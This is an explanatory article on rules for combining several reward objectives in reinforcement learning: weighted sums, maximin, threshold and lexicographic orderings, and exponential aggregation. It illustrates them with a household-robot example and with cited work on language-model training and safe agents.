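# Soft-min and exponential aggregation of multiple objectives in reinforcement learning

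## Several objectives and one decision

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In the standard version, the reward is a single number. Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses several numbers, one for each thing the designer cares about, so it needs a rule for combining them into one decision. Exponential aggregation is one such rule. It passes the agent's prospects on each objective through a curve that drops steeply where the agent does badly and flattens where it does well, then adds up the results. The total depends mainly on the objective on which the agent does worst. The rule is therefore one of the soft-min functions, which stay close to the smallest of several numbers but still respond to all of them.

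Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that most work either assumes one objective or combines several in a simple linear sum. They give the example of a water reservoir that feeds a hydroelectric plant. The engineer assigns a large penalty to floods, a positive reward to power output and a negative reward to every time step in which farmers lack irrigation water. The engineer then trains the agent, checks its behaviour, adjusts the numbers and retrains it until the behaviour seems acceptable. This search covers only the reward settings the engineer happened to try, so the first acceptable result may be far from the best one.

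### Rewards, values and the choice of an action

The formal setting is the multi-objective Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving between states after each action, probabilities for the starting state, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function. It differs from the ordinary single-objective process only in its reward function, which returns a list with one number per objective.

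Take a household robot. Its state covers where it stands, how much charge it has and which rooms are dirty; its actions are things like driving, vacuuming and docking. After every action it receives one reward for the battery and another for cleaning. Since docking now may permit more cleaning later, the robot has to look past the next reward. The value of objective k is the total future reward that the agent expects on it, with later rewards counting for less:

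Vₖ = E[rₖ(1) + γ·rₖ(2) + γ²·rₖ(3) + …]

Here rₖ(1) is the next reward on objective k, rₖ(2) is the one after it, and E is the average over random outcomes. With γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

The agent has to learn these values from experience. For each action open to it in each state, it keeps one estimate per objective of the value that will follow, which researchers call a Q-value. The standard method for learning such estimates, Q-learning, needs two changes to cope with several objectives, as Hayes and colleagues explain. The agent stores a list of Q-values for each action where it used to store one, and an aggregation rule (they call it a utility or scalarisation function) determines which action counts as best. After each step the agent nudges every estimate toward what it has just experienced:

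Qₖ(s, a) ← Qₖ(s, a) + α[rₖ + γ·Qₖ(s′, a′) − Qₖ(s, a)]

In this formula, s is the old state, a the action, s′ the new state, α the learning rate, and a′ the action that the aggregation rule ranks first in the new state. Suppose the robot's estimates for vacuuming are 1 on the battery and 8 on cleaning. It vacuums and receives rewards of −0.1 on the battery and 1 on cleaning, and a′ has estimates of 1 and 9. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the battery estimate falls to 0.98 and the cleaning estimate rises to 8.11.

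The Q-values for the two objectives are updated separately, but the aggregation rule still affects both because it selects the next action, a′. Two robots with identical rewards and different rules will generally learn different Q-values, because the value of an action depends on what the robot does afterwards. Designers can also apply the rule earlier, to single rewards or to the outcome of each run, and if the rule is curved, doing so changes the robot's behaviour.

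### Three options for the robot

Suppose that the robot has three plans to choose from, with these (invented) values:

| Option | Battery reserve | Rooms cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 6 |
| C | 3.2 | 3.2 |

With one objective, any two plans can be ranked, because either one has the higher value or they tie. With two objectives, each plan may be better on a different one. A beats both B and C on rooms but loses to both on the battery. B also beats C on rooms and loses to it on the battery, though only by 0.2. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes this generally as a partial ordering, in which lists of values settle some comparisons and leave others open. Only a further function from lists to single numbers settles them all.

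Two options can be compared without such a function only when one is at least as good as the other on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The better option then "Pareto-dominates" the other. For example, B would eliminate a fourth plan with values (2, 5), because B is better on both objectives. The Pareto front is the set of options that remain after all dominated options are removed. Replacing one of these with another option can improve one objective only by worsening another. A, B and C all lie on the front.

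The moves between A, B and C differ in how much cleaning they give up for each extra unit of battery reserve. Moving from A to B loses 4 on cleaning and gains 3 on the battery, or about 1.3 units of cleaning per unit of reserve. Moving from B to C loses 2.8 on cleaning and gains 0.2 on the battery, or 14 units of cleaning per unit of reserve. Every aggregation rule implies an exchange rate, the amount of one objective that is worth one more unit of another. Under some rules this rate stays the same as the battery runs down, and under others it changes.

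Multi-policy methods compute a set of efficient plans and let a person choose among them, so no rule for choosing has to be built in. A dissertation by Ropke (2026) shows how to extend established single-objective methods to learn the Pareto front, and then develops alternatives to the front that reflect decision-makers' preferences more directly. This approach suits a dam or a wind farm, where a council or an operator can study the choices in advance. It becomes harder as the number of objectives grows (Hayes and colleagues mention an analysis with about seventeen for the purchase of a single tank), and it is of little use for a robot that must decide every few seconds while it is still learning. For that reason, Al-Husaini and Rolf (2022), in *Getting Priorities Right*, rule it out for agents that keep learning for as long as they operate.

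If the agent has to decide alone, its choice depends heavily on the shape of the curve its rule applies to each value. A function is concave if its graph bends downward, so that each further unit of input adds less to the output than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. (A straight line is the limiting case, where each unit adds the same.) The square root is concave: going from 0 to 1 adds 1, while going from 9 to 10 adds about 0.16. When a rule applies the same concave curve to every value before adding, balanced results score better relative to lopsided ones. The pairs (5, 5) and (1, 9) both sum to 10, but their square roots sum to about 4.5 and 4, respectively. A curve that bends more sharply gives balance a larger advantage, and the exponential curve bends very sharply.

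### Whether several objectives are really one

*A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, made the case for the field to AI safety researchers. A commenter asked whether multi-objective RL was anything more than ordinary reinforcement learning with a complicated objective. The objection is that an agent that computes the list of values V and applies the function S to it is simply maximising S(V).

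This correctly describes what the agent ends up maximising, but it leaves open which S to use, which is the hard part. A designer who uses a weighted sum can apply the weights to the reward beforehand and run any standard algorithm. This generally fails with a nonlinear function, because standard algorithms rely on rewards adding up over time, and applying the function to the total reward gives a different result from applying it to each reward and adding the results. Vamplew and colleagues reverse the reduction by treating the ordinary case as a multi-objective problem with a single objective and a function that leaves its value unchanged.

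The same commenter granted that a person can inspect V and change S while the agent is running, neither of which is possible with a single number. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the benefit of inspecting V with a robot that has smashed a vase. A single-number agent could report only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. An agent that kept the objectives separate could report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by half a percentage point. The owner could then dispute the estimate or argue that saving the vase was worth the risk to the dog.

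They also point to two studies of the same engineering task, controlling a wet clutch so that it engages quickly and smoothly. The original study used one reward that covered both aims and got acceptable results. A follow-up tried several aggregation functions with various settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than the original ones. This is only one task, but it fits the complaint about the reservoir that a designer who commits to a single formula at the start may never find out what the alternatives would have achieved.

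Vamplew and Foale (2021) dispute the assumption, which they attribute to Silver and colleagues, that a single-number reward is adequate for general intelligence. They also consider building general intelligence on such a reward an unacceptable safety risk. The choice between aggregation rules does not depend on these stronger claims, because it arises whenever the designer cares about more than one thing and the agent must act.

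### Where the question arose

An animal has to eat, drink and rest, and a large surplus of water does not reduce its hunger. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) describes models in which an agent has several separate drives and earns reward for keeping each near a set point. Researchers usually merge the drives into one reward, but the paper points out that the relative importance of the drives may be unknown or may vary.

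Robots have similar needs. Al-Husaini and Rolf study agents that receive an extra reward for curiosity, which helps them discover useful places but can also get them into trouble. In their example, a drone runs out of battery while searching for new charging stations. Older robot designs let an urgent behaviour block all the others, so they missed actions that would have served two needs at once. Other work imitated hormones, but engineers had to write the equations by hand for each system. Al-Husaini and Rolf wanted a general decision rule that would do the same job, and they tested an exponential one against the weighted sum.

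Safety researchers use several objectives because an agent that maximises one measure may damage everything the measure leaves out. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) gave their agents two objectives, a primary task and a penalty for disturbing the environment, so that a mobile robot would avoid knocking things over on its way. They compared several non-linear ways of choosing actions from the two values. Smith and colleagues propose extending the idea to many objectives, each acting as a check on the others. For instance, an agent with separate objectives for human happiness and human autonomy would have a reason not to make people happy by taking away their freedom. They concede that more objectives may make the agent harder to predict, and that a cautious enough rule could leave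 it unable to act.

The most recent setting is language model training. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to call external software tools, with one reward of 0 or 1 for the correct format and another between −3 and 3 for making the right call. In a coding task, they used three rewards, for working code, length and bugs. The usual practice is to add such rewards and compare each response's total with the totals of other responses to the same question. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) also describes a weighted sum as a standard approach.

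With two pass-or-fail rewards of equal weight, a sum of this kind gives the same total to a response that passes only the first and one that passes only the second. Liu and colleagues also found that weights do not reliably express priorities. When one objective was much easier than the others, the model often concentrated on it whatever the weights were. They tested a remedy that gives the easy reward only once the hard one has reached a set level, which is close to the threshold rules that safety researchers had tried. Their own method is still a weighted sum, but it rescales each reward separately before adding. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the rewards separate for longer by working out which parts of a response each reward depends on and directing the credit or blame there.

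### Four positions

A weighted sum multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds the results, so a unit of one objective always trades for the same amount of another. Other methods protect the worst-off objective first. Maximin picks the option whose lowest value is highest, while a threshold rule brings a protected objective up to a set level before pursuing anything else. Exponential aggregation, which Matthias Rolf proposed in 2020 as multi-objective reward exponentials (MORE), maximises the negative sum of exp(−value), so shortfalls weigh heavily and surpluses hardly count. A logarithmic variant, split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA), keeps the exponential curve for negative values but uses a logarithm for positive ones, so large gains still matter.

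## The case for a weighted sum

With weights w₁, w₂, …, the weighted sum of the values V₁, V₂, … is

S = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

The agent takes the option with the highest S. Suppose the household robot's battery reserve and cleaning each have a weight of 1. Option A then scores 0 + 10 = 10, B scores 3 + 6 = 9, and C scores 3.2 + 3.2 = 6.4. The robot picks A, which cleans ten rooms and leaves the battery empty. Critics would blame the rule for the empty battery. A defender would answer that the designer chose equal weights, which make a unit of reserve worth exactly one room, and that A is the best plan under those weights.

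### One reward for everything

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the broadest argument for a single number. It proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel rewarded for keeping its hunger down has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and stop others from stealing them. This takes perception, memory and some social skill, although the squirrel isn't rewarded for these separately.

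Their other main example is the board game Go. Researchers had long studied openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had found it hard to combine the results. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. It still learned to balance influence against territory and attack against defence. No designer had to decide how much each should count, because each mattered only as much as it contributed to winning.

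The same reasoning partly covers the robot. A robot with an empty battery can't clean tomorrow, so a designer could drop the battery reward, reward only cleaning over a long period, and let the robot learn what a unit of charge is worth. This works when one objective matters only as a means to another. It doesn't help with a robot that should clean quickly and avoid breaking vases, because keeping a vase intact doesn't help it clean.

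Where objectives matter separately, Silver and colleagues use weights, writing that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". They class multi-objective learning as a special case and argue that a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases, but that the reverse is usually not true. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that Richard Sutton, one of Silver's co-authors, was blunter after they gave a talk on the subject in 2015, stating that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

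The hypothesis supports any particular set of weights less than this suggests. Silver and colleagues expect intelligence to emerge under almost any reward, even +1 for every round pebble collected, since a capable pebble collector might have to learn about tides, build tools or found a company. Their claim concerns the abilities an agent acquires, whereas an aggregation rule determines what the agent uses them for. Vamplew and colleagues note that the pebble collector resembles the paperclip maximiser, an AI safety thought experiment about the dangers of pursuing one simple goal without limit.

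### Standard algorithms and fixed exchange rates

A narrower argument for the weighted sum is that it works with any standard algorithm, because the designer can apply the weights to the rewards beforehand:

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ = E[(w₁r₁(1) + w₂r₂(1)) + γ·(w₁r₁(2) + w₂r₂(2)) + …]

If vacuuming earns a reward of −0.1 for the battery and 1 for cleaning at every step, and γ is 0.9, the two values are −1 and 10, which add up to 9. The combined reward of 0.9 per step also has a value of 9. Any convergence proof for the standard algorithm therefore still applies. The agent also doesn't need to track how much of each reward it has already collected, as it does under some curved rules.

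Vamplew and colleagues, who oppose single-number rewards, concede that multi-objective methods generally need more computation, especially compared with a weighted sum. They add that programmers have optimised these methods less thoroughly, and that multi-objective work is less than 1% of reinforcement learning research.

A second advantage is that anyone can read the exchange rate off the weights. If the battery has weight w and cleaning has weight 1 − w, one unit of reserve is worth w/(1 − w) rooms, however full the battery is. The three options then score 10(1 − w) for A, 6 − 3w for B and 3.2 for C:

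| Battery weight | A | B | C | Robot picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.2 | A |
| 0.60 | 4 | 4.2 | 3.2 | B |
| 0.90 | 1 | 3.3 | 3.2 | B |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 3.15 | 3.2 | C |

B overtakes A at a weight of 4/7 (about 0.57), and C overtakes B at 14/15 (about 0.93). These weights correspond to exchange rates of about 1.3 rooms per unit of reserve for the move from A to B and 14 for the move from B to C. A designer who thinks a unit of reserve is worth two or three rooms gets B and can explain the choice in those terms.

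Finally, adding 1 to any objective's value raises S by that objective's weight, however high or low that value already is. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) shows how useful this can be in training search agents, which are language models that look up evidence before they answer. Their reward is a score for the answer plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding the evidence, with both scores between 0 and 1. A perfect answer always outranks a worthless one, but good retrieval can make up for a shortfall of up to 0.25 in the answer score. When all attempts at a question get the same answer score, the retrieval bonus still separates them and gives the model something to learn from. If all the answers scored zero, a rule that used only the lower of the two scores would rate every attempt the same.

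### Weighted sums in language-model training

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, with equal weights. *ReasonXL* (2026) describes models trained to reason in German, Italian, Spanish or French, with a weight of 1 on accuracy, 0.2 on using the right language and 0.1 on format.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and gives larger examples. Kimi k1.5 adds an explicitly weighted length reward to its other rewards. GLM-4.5V combines rewards across many kinds of image-and-text task, and its developers found that a weak reward for one capability could disrupt training on the others. Shen and colleagues consider the difficulty structural because someone has to tune the weights by hand and the components may push the model in conflicting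 directions.

*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) describes tuning the weights for a system that answers questions in one language from evidence in English. Its main rewards cover the language of the answer, its grounding in the evidence and a judge's verdict. The developers first gave each reward a weight of 1, then cut the language weight to 0.5 to stop that reward from dominating early training. If it dominates, the model can learn to use less of the evidence.

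The sum also includes a length score that equals 1 for answers of up to 3,500 characters and falls linearly after that. Shortening an answer from 3,000 characters to 2,000 therefore doesn't raise the score. The total is still a sum, but one of its components stops increasing once it reaches a threshold, so weighted sums and curved rules are less distinct in practice than in theory.

The wide use of weighted sums shows that they work and take little effort. It is weak evidence that they beat the alternatives, since a developer whose training algorithm optimizes a single number has good reason to try a sum first.

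### Compromises that no weights can reach

The rule's best-known limitation is geometric. On a graph with battery reserve on the horizontal axis and rooms cleaned on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line that slopes downward. With equal weights, the line drops by one room for each extra unit of reserve, and a larger battery weight makes it steeper. Higher totals lie on parallel lines farther from the origin, so the agent's choice is the last option the line touches as it moves outward without tilting.

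Plans A, B and C form a front that bulges outward, because B lies well beyond the straight line from A to C. A sliding line with a suitable slope therefore touches B last. The options (0, 10), (10, 0) and (4, 4) form a front with a different shape. None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front, but the front bends inward at (4, 4). The line between the extremes passes through (5, 5), so (4, 4) lies on the side nearer the origin.

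No choice of weights makes the agent pick (4, 4). With weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, (0, 10), (10, 0) and (4, 4) score 10(1 − w), 10w and 4. The compromise beats (0, 10) only if w is above 0.6, and it beats (10, 0) only if w is below 0.4. A designer who adjusts w to find the compromise will see the agent switch from (0, 10) at w = 0.49 to (10, 0) at w = 0.51.

A defender of the weighted sum can accept its geometric limit and deny that it is a fault. If one unit of the first objective is worth one unit of the second at every level, the agent is right to reject (4, 4), which totals 8, when a total of 10 is available. A coin toss between the extremes would even average (5, 5), though no single run would deliver it. The limit matters only to a designer who would choose (4, 4), perhaps because a zero on either objective is a disaster. For that designer, the exchange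 rate changes as an objective runs low, and no fixed weights can express that.

### The reply to Silver and colleagues

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) raise several objections to the DeepMind paper in *Scalar reward is not enough*, including the problem of unreachable compromises. They accept that a single reward can account for some abilities, such as imitation and acquiring knowledge, but deny that it can account for all of them or that a weighted total always captures what a decision-maker wants. Some preferences are lexicographic, meaning that any improvement on the first objective, however small, outranks every improvement on the second. In general, no single number can represent such an ordering. Objectives may also play out over very different periods, which makes it hard to balance them sensibly in a single time step.

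The objection about lexicographic preferences matters less in practice. When scores have a smallest step and an upper limit, a large enough weight on the higher-priority score reproduces the ordering exactly. For example, if a test is either passed or failed and a style score runs from 0 to 1, a weight of 2 on the test ranks every pass above every fail. No fixed weight guarantees this ordering if the higher-priority score can vary by arbitrarily small amounts.

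Vamplew and colleagues also object that a single reward commits the agent to one set of weights. They imagine a self-driving car trained on a reward that mixes travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. If fuel becomes much more expensive, the developer has to redefine the reward and retrain the car. A car that had kept the four rewards separate, and had learned good policies for various preferences in advance, could put more weight on fuel and switch policies immediately. The example supports keeping the rewards separate, but it doesn't count against a weighted sum, because the second car still adds up weighted values.

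Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, apply this remedy to language models. Their algorithm builds a small collection of models and guarantees that, for any weights a user might choose, at least one model's total is close to the best achievable. Similar weights give similar totals, so one model can serve a range of nearby weights. In the robot example, A is best at a battery weight of 0.55, scoring 4.5, but B scores 4.35, so a designer who kept only B would lose little at that weight.

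The guarantee covers only weighted totals. If the options are (0, 10), (10, 0) and (4, 4), a collection can satisfy it without including (4, 4), even if a user wants that option, because whatever the weights, one of the other two has the highest total.

### Adjusting the weights

When a weighted sum gives a bad result, users usually adjust the weights or rescale the rewards before adding them. This is harder than the table for the robot suggests. Kim and colleagues note that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may choose weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and still get a model that doesn't behave as intended. Vamplew and colleagues found that, for agents meant to avoid side effects, finding a safe policy on some problems took much more tuning with a single reward than with several.

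Liu and colleagues measured the problem on a language model that was learning to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. With ordinary training, the first two reductions changed the share of overlong answers on a hard competition test by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at 0.25. Once they applied their remedy and gave the length reward only for correct answers, lowering its weight had a steady effect. Weights can therefore work as intended, but here the designers had to change the rewards first.

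Normalising each reward separately also leaves an imbalance, which *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) identifies and corrects with another set of weights.

Other methods change the weights during training. *SAW* (2026) reports that under equal weights, one reward in a tool-use task levelled off early while the other was still changing. Its method therefore varies the weights by stage of training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* shifts weight toward rewards that still have room to improve. Both methods still use a weighted sum at each moment, but over the course of training a unit of progress counts for less once an objective is nearly satisfied, a diminishing return that fixed weights rule out.

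A fixed weight that suits the household robot when its battery is low can be wrong when its battery is high. A battery weight of 0.6 keeps the robot from running out of charge by making each unit of reserve worth 1.5 rooms. Suppose the robot later has ample charge and must choose between ending with 20 units and 6 clean rooms or 24 units and 1 clean room. The first plan scores 14.4 and the second 14.8, so the robot leaves five more rooms dirty to add four units to a battery that already has enough.

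## The case for protecting the worst-off objective first

Maximin keeps the robot from topping up an ample battery while rooms stay dirty, because it scores each option on its lowest value alone:

S = min(V₁, V₂, …)

The plan with 20 units of charge and 6 clean rooms scores 6, and the plan with 24 units and 1 clean room scores 1, so the robot cleans. Of the three original options, A scores 0, B scores 3 and C scores 3.2, so the robot picks C.

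Under this rule, no number of clean rooms makes up for any loss of charge while the battery has the lower value. The robot picks C over B, giving up 2.8 rooms for 0.2 units of reserve. It would still pick C if B offered 600 clean rooms instead of 6, because B's lowest value would still be 3.

The priorities reverse when the other objective becomes the worst. At 3 units of charge and 6 rooms, more charge raises S and another room doesn't, but at 7 units and 6 rooms, only another room helps. The graph of S therefore has a sharp corner, or kink, wherever the two values are equal. This is awkward for algorithms that learn by following slopes, because the slope jumps at the balanced point, which is where the rule pushes the agent.

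Leximin compares the lowest values first, as maximin does, but breaks ties by comparing the next lowest, and so on. A plan with values (3.2, 5) ties with C under maximin, although it is better on rooms and no worse on the battery, while leximin picks the new plan. The tie-breaker matters only when values are exactly equal, so leximin still prefers C to B.

### When objectives stand for people

Few owners would give up 2.8 clean rooms for so little battery charge. The trade looks more reasonable if the two values describe how well two people are doing. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people who had to choose the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it would accept inequalities only if they benefited the worst-off. On this view, one person's large gain doesn't make up for another person's loss. The argument is much weaker when the objectives all serve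 one owner, because the same person bears the loss and gets the gain.

Protecting the worst-off objective applies directly to language-model training. Developers often train models on human judgments of their responses, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and usually fit one reward model to all the judges. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes an alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a separate reward model to each group of judges and maximises the reward of the group whose reward is currently lowest. This protection weakened as the minority group's share of the data shrank. The model's responses scored worse for the minority and fell well short of those from a model trained on the minority's true preferences.

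Maximising the minimum can leave the worst-off group with a lower score than another rule would. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares ways for a central server to combine rewards from separate groups. In one comparison, the minimum rule made the groups' scores almost equal, but the lowest score was about 0.28, compared with 0.31 under a rule that gave every group an adaptive weight. The gap is small, though the adaptive rule also protected the worst-off group better in tests with a different reward. *APPA* (2026) suggests a reason: the minimum rule discards the other groups' rewards at each step, and learning may stall once the worst group improves.

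Some fairness rules favour balance but still count the better-off objectives. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) uses the generalised Gini rule, which sorts the values from lowest to highest and adds them with weights that shrink along the list. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, A scores about 3.3, B scores 4 and C scores 3.2, so the robot picks B. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) sorts the values in the same way but compares running totals. By this test (5, 3) beats (8, 0), because its totals are 3 and 8 rather than 0 and 8. The test rules out none of A, B and C, so a person would have to choose among them.

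### When one objective is a safety requirement

A designer may want to put one objective first, even when another has a lower value, because failure on it is unacceptable. The threshold rule does this. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives the procedure for an agent with a ranked list of objectives and a threshold for each. The agent starts with all available actions and drops those whose Q-value on the first objective is below the threshold. If no action reaches the threshold, the agent keeps only those with the highest Q-value on that objective. It then repeats the process on the remaining actions with the next objective.

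Suppose the robot first tries to meet a battery threshold and then cleans as many rooms as it can. With a threshold of 3, both B and C pass, and the robot picks B. At 3.1, only C passes. At 0, A also passes, and the robot picks it because it has the most rooms. At 5, no option passes, so the robot picks C, which has the fullest battery. The choice therefore depends on the threshold, and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* notes that its value may be somewhat arbitrary.

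A strict lexicographic rule needs no threshold, because the second objective only breaks ties on the first. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives such orderings from axioms about preferences, with safety as the motivation. There, the agent compares plans first by their probability of staying safe and then by their expected reward. It would prefer a plan that is 99.9% safe with a reward of 1 to a plan that is 99.8% safe with a reward of 100.

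Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that ranking safety first, unlike setting a fixed limit, lets a designer ask for an agent that is as safe as possible without knowing how safe it can be. A limit of one collision per thousand trips, for example, may be impossible to meet on a busy road and far too lax on an empty one.

### How an agent can learn to maximise the minimum

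Maximin is easy to apply to three known plans but hard to learn, because it is nonlinear and the designer can't apply it to the rewards beforehand. One shortcut is to keep a separate Q-value for each objective and take the action whose lowest Q-value is highest. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) uses a method of this kind as a baseline and explains why it learns slowly. If all Q-values start at zero, the lowest stays at zero until the agent has found rewards of every kind, which rarely happens early in training.

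Their own method begins by describing a policy through d(s, a), the frequency with which the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. Each value is then a plain sum over states and actions:

Vₖ = Σ d(s, a)·rₖ(s, a)

The frequencies must be consistent with how actions lead from one state to the next. Subject to that, the task is to choose d and a number c to maximise c while keeping every Vₖ at least c. This is a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem with a linear goal and linear constraints.

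Solving it directly requires the rewards and the transition probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't know. But every linear programme has a companion problem, its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual is a search for weights that are never negative and sum to 1:

max over policies of min(V₁, V₂, …) = min over weights of [max over policies of (w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …)]

Maximin learning relies on weighted sums, but the algorithm sets the weights. For any given weights, standard algorithms can find the policy with the highest weighted sum. The maximin algorithm searches for the weights that make this highest sum as small as possible. Moving weight from an objective on which the agent does well to one on which it does badly lowers the sum, so the search shifts weight toward the worst objective. Because this highest sum is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, a search that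 keeps moving downhill can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one.

Knowing the optimal weights is not enough to determine the maximin policy. Park and colleagues show this with a single state and three actions, whose rewards are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Equal weights solve the dual problem and give the first two actions a weighted reward of 1.5 and the third a weighted reward of 1. An agent that breaks the tie by always taking the first action gets no reward on the second objective. The maximin policy takes each of the first two actions half the time and averages 1.5 on both objectives.

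They single out this policy with entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus of strength α for randomness. The agent then takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's weighted Q-value including the bonus, so tied actions are equally likely. With α = 0.1, it takes each of the first two actions 49.8% of the time and the third 0.3% of the time.

The full algorithm starts with equal weights, then alternates between training the Q-values on the weighted reward and updating the weights. To update the weights, it makes several copies of the Q-values, trains each copy for one step with slightly different weights, and fits a straight line to the results to estimate how the total changes with each weight. It then changes the weights to reduce the total and discards the copies.

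Park and colleagues tested the algorithm in a four-room maze with one item of the first type and three of the second, placed near different exits. Their agent scored 0.96 on the first type and 2.88 on the second. An agent trained on the average reward scored 0.76 and 2.56, and the baseline with separate Q-values scored 0.64 and 0.60. An agent can collect everything in this maze, so the same outcome is best under both maximin and the average. The result is evidence that the algorithm learns well, but it provides little evidence about how maximin trades off conflicting objectives.

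The objectives in the traffic-light task conflict, because a green light for some cars is a red light for others. Each of the four roads into a junction had its own objective, based on the waiting time of its cars, and more cars came from the north and south. The worst-off road scored −1,455 under the new algorithm, −1,837 under the baseline and −2,397 under the average reward. The standard deviation across the roads was about 175 under the new algorithm and 937 under the average reward. The algorithm gave the north and south roads weights of 0.43 and 0.30, and the other two 0.15 and 0.12. The gap between the roads widened again when weight learning was switched off.

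Several of the same researchers have since simplified the method. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025) treat the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They prove that the final policy converges, a stronger result than convergence of the average over all the policies tried along the way. They also bound the number of iterations and samples the method needs and report that it beats earlier baselines in many environments.

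If fairness has to hold for every combination of 20 yes-or-no characteristics, there are more than a million groups, each with its own objective. The algorithms in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) can still maximise the reward of the worst-off group, although in large environments they need the groups to have some additional structure.

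### Learning objectives in order of priority

Strict priority raises a different problem, because learned estimates almost never tie exactly. A difference of 0.001 between battery estimates, perhaps from noise, would stop the robot from considering cleaning. Skalse and colleagues therefore use a tolerance, τ. The agent keeps every action whose first Q-value is within τ of the best, then applies the same test to the remaining actions for each later objective in turn. With the battery first, a tolerance of 0.1 leaves only C. A tolerance of 0.25 also keeps B, which the agent then chooses because it cleans more rooms. Unlike a fixed threshold, the cut-off moves with the best result the agent can achieve.

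In 1998, Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári published the same method with a tolerance of zero. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also describes work by Wray and colleagues in which the order of priority depends on the state, so a robot could put its battery first only when it is far from its dock.

Skalse and colleagues prove that their agent converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under certain conditions. The main ones are finite numbers of states and actions, bounded rewards, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. The tolerance τ must also be smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions, which designers generally can't know in advance. For larger tolerances, the guarantee is only that the loss on each of the top two objectives is eventually at most τ/(1 − γ), which is 1 when γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1.

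For larger problems, the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters directly. It improves each objective while penalties hold the higher-priority objectives near the levels they have reached. In effect, it maximises a weighted sum whose weights keep changing, as in the maximin algorithm.

Skalse and colleagues' safety experiments gave mixed results. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart without leaving a safe zone, all their algorithms learned fairly safe behaviour, and one also matched the rewards of ordinary algorithms that ignored safety. In a grid with dangerous squares, that same algorithm was the safest but earned no reward. At a busy road junction, every algorithm tested had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, though it still learned to reach its destination more often. They describe this as failing gracefully, which is generous given that the algorithms did not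 learn to drive more safely.

They also say that their algorithms guarantee safety only in the final policy, not during learning. A separate safeguard can help during learning. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* cites work by Krasowski and colleagues on replacing or blocking unsafe actions just before the agent takes them, which lets the agent keep learning.

*Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (Xue, Bu and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on regret for each objective in environments with a linear structure. Regret is the total reward an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. The bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes halve the bound on average regret per episode. The bound is also multiplied by 1 for the first objective, 1 + λ for the second and 1 + λ + λ² for the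 third, where λ measures how strongly the objectives conflict. If λ is 2, these factors are 1, 3 and 7. Conflict therefore doesn't loosen the bound for the top priority, but it loosens the other bounds progressively down the list.

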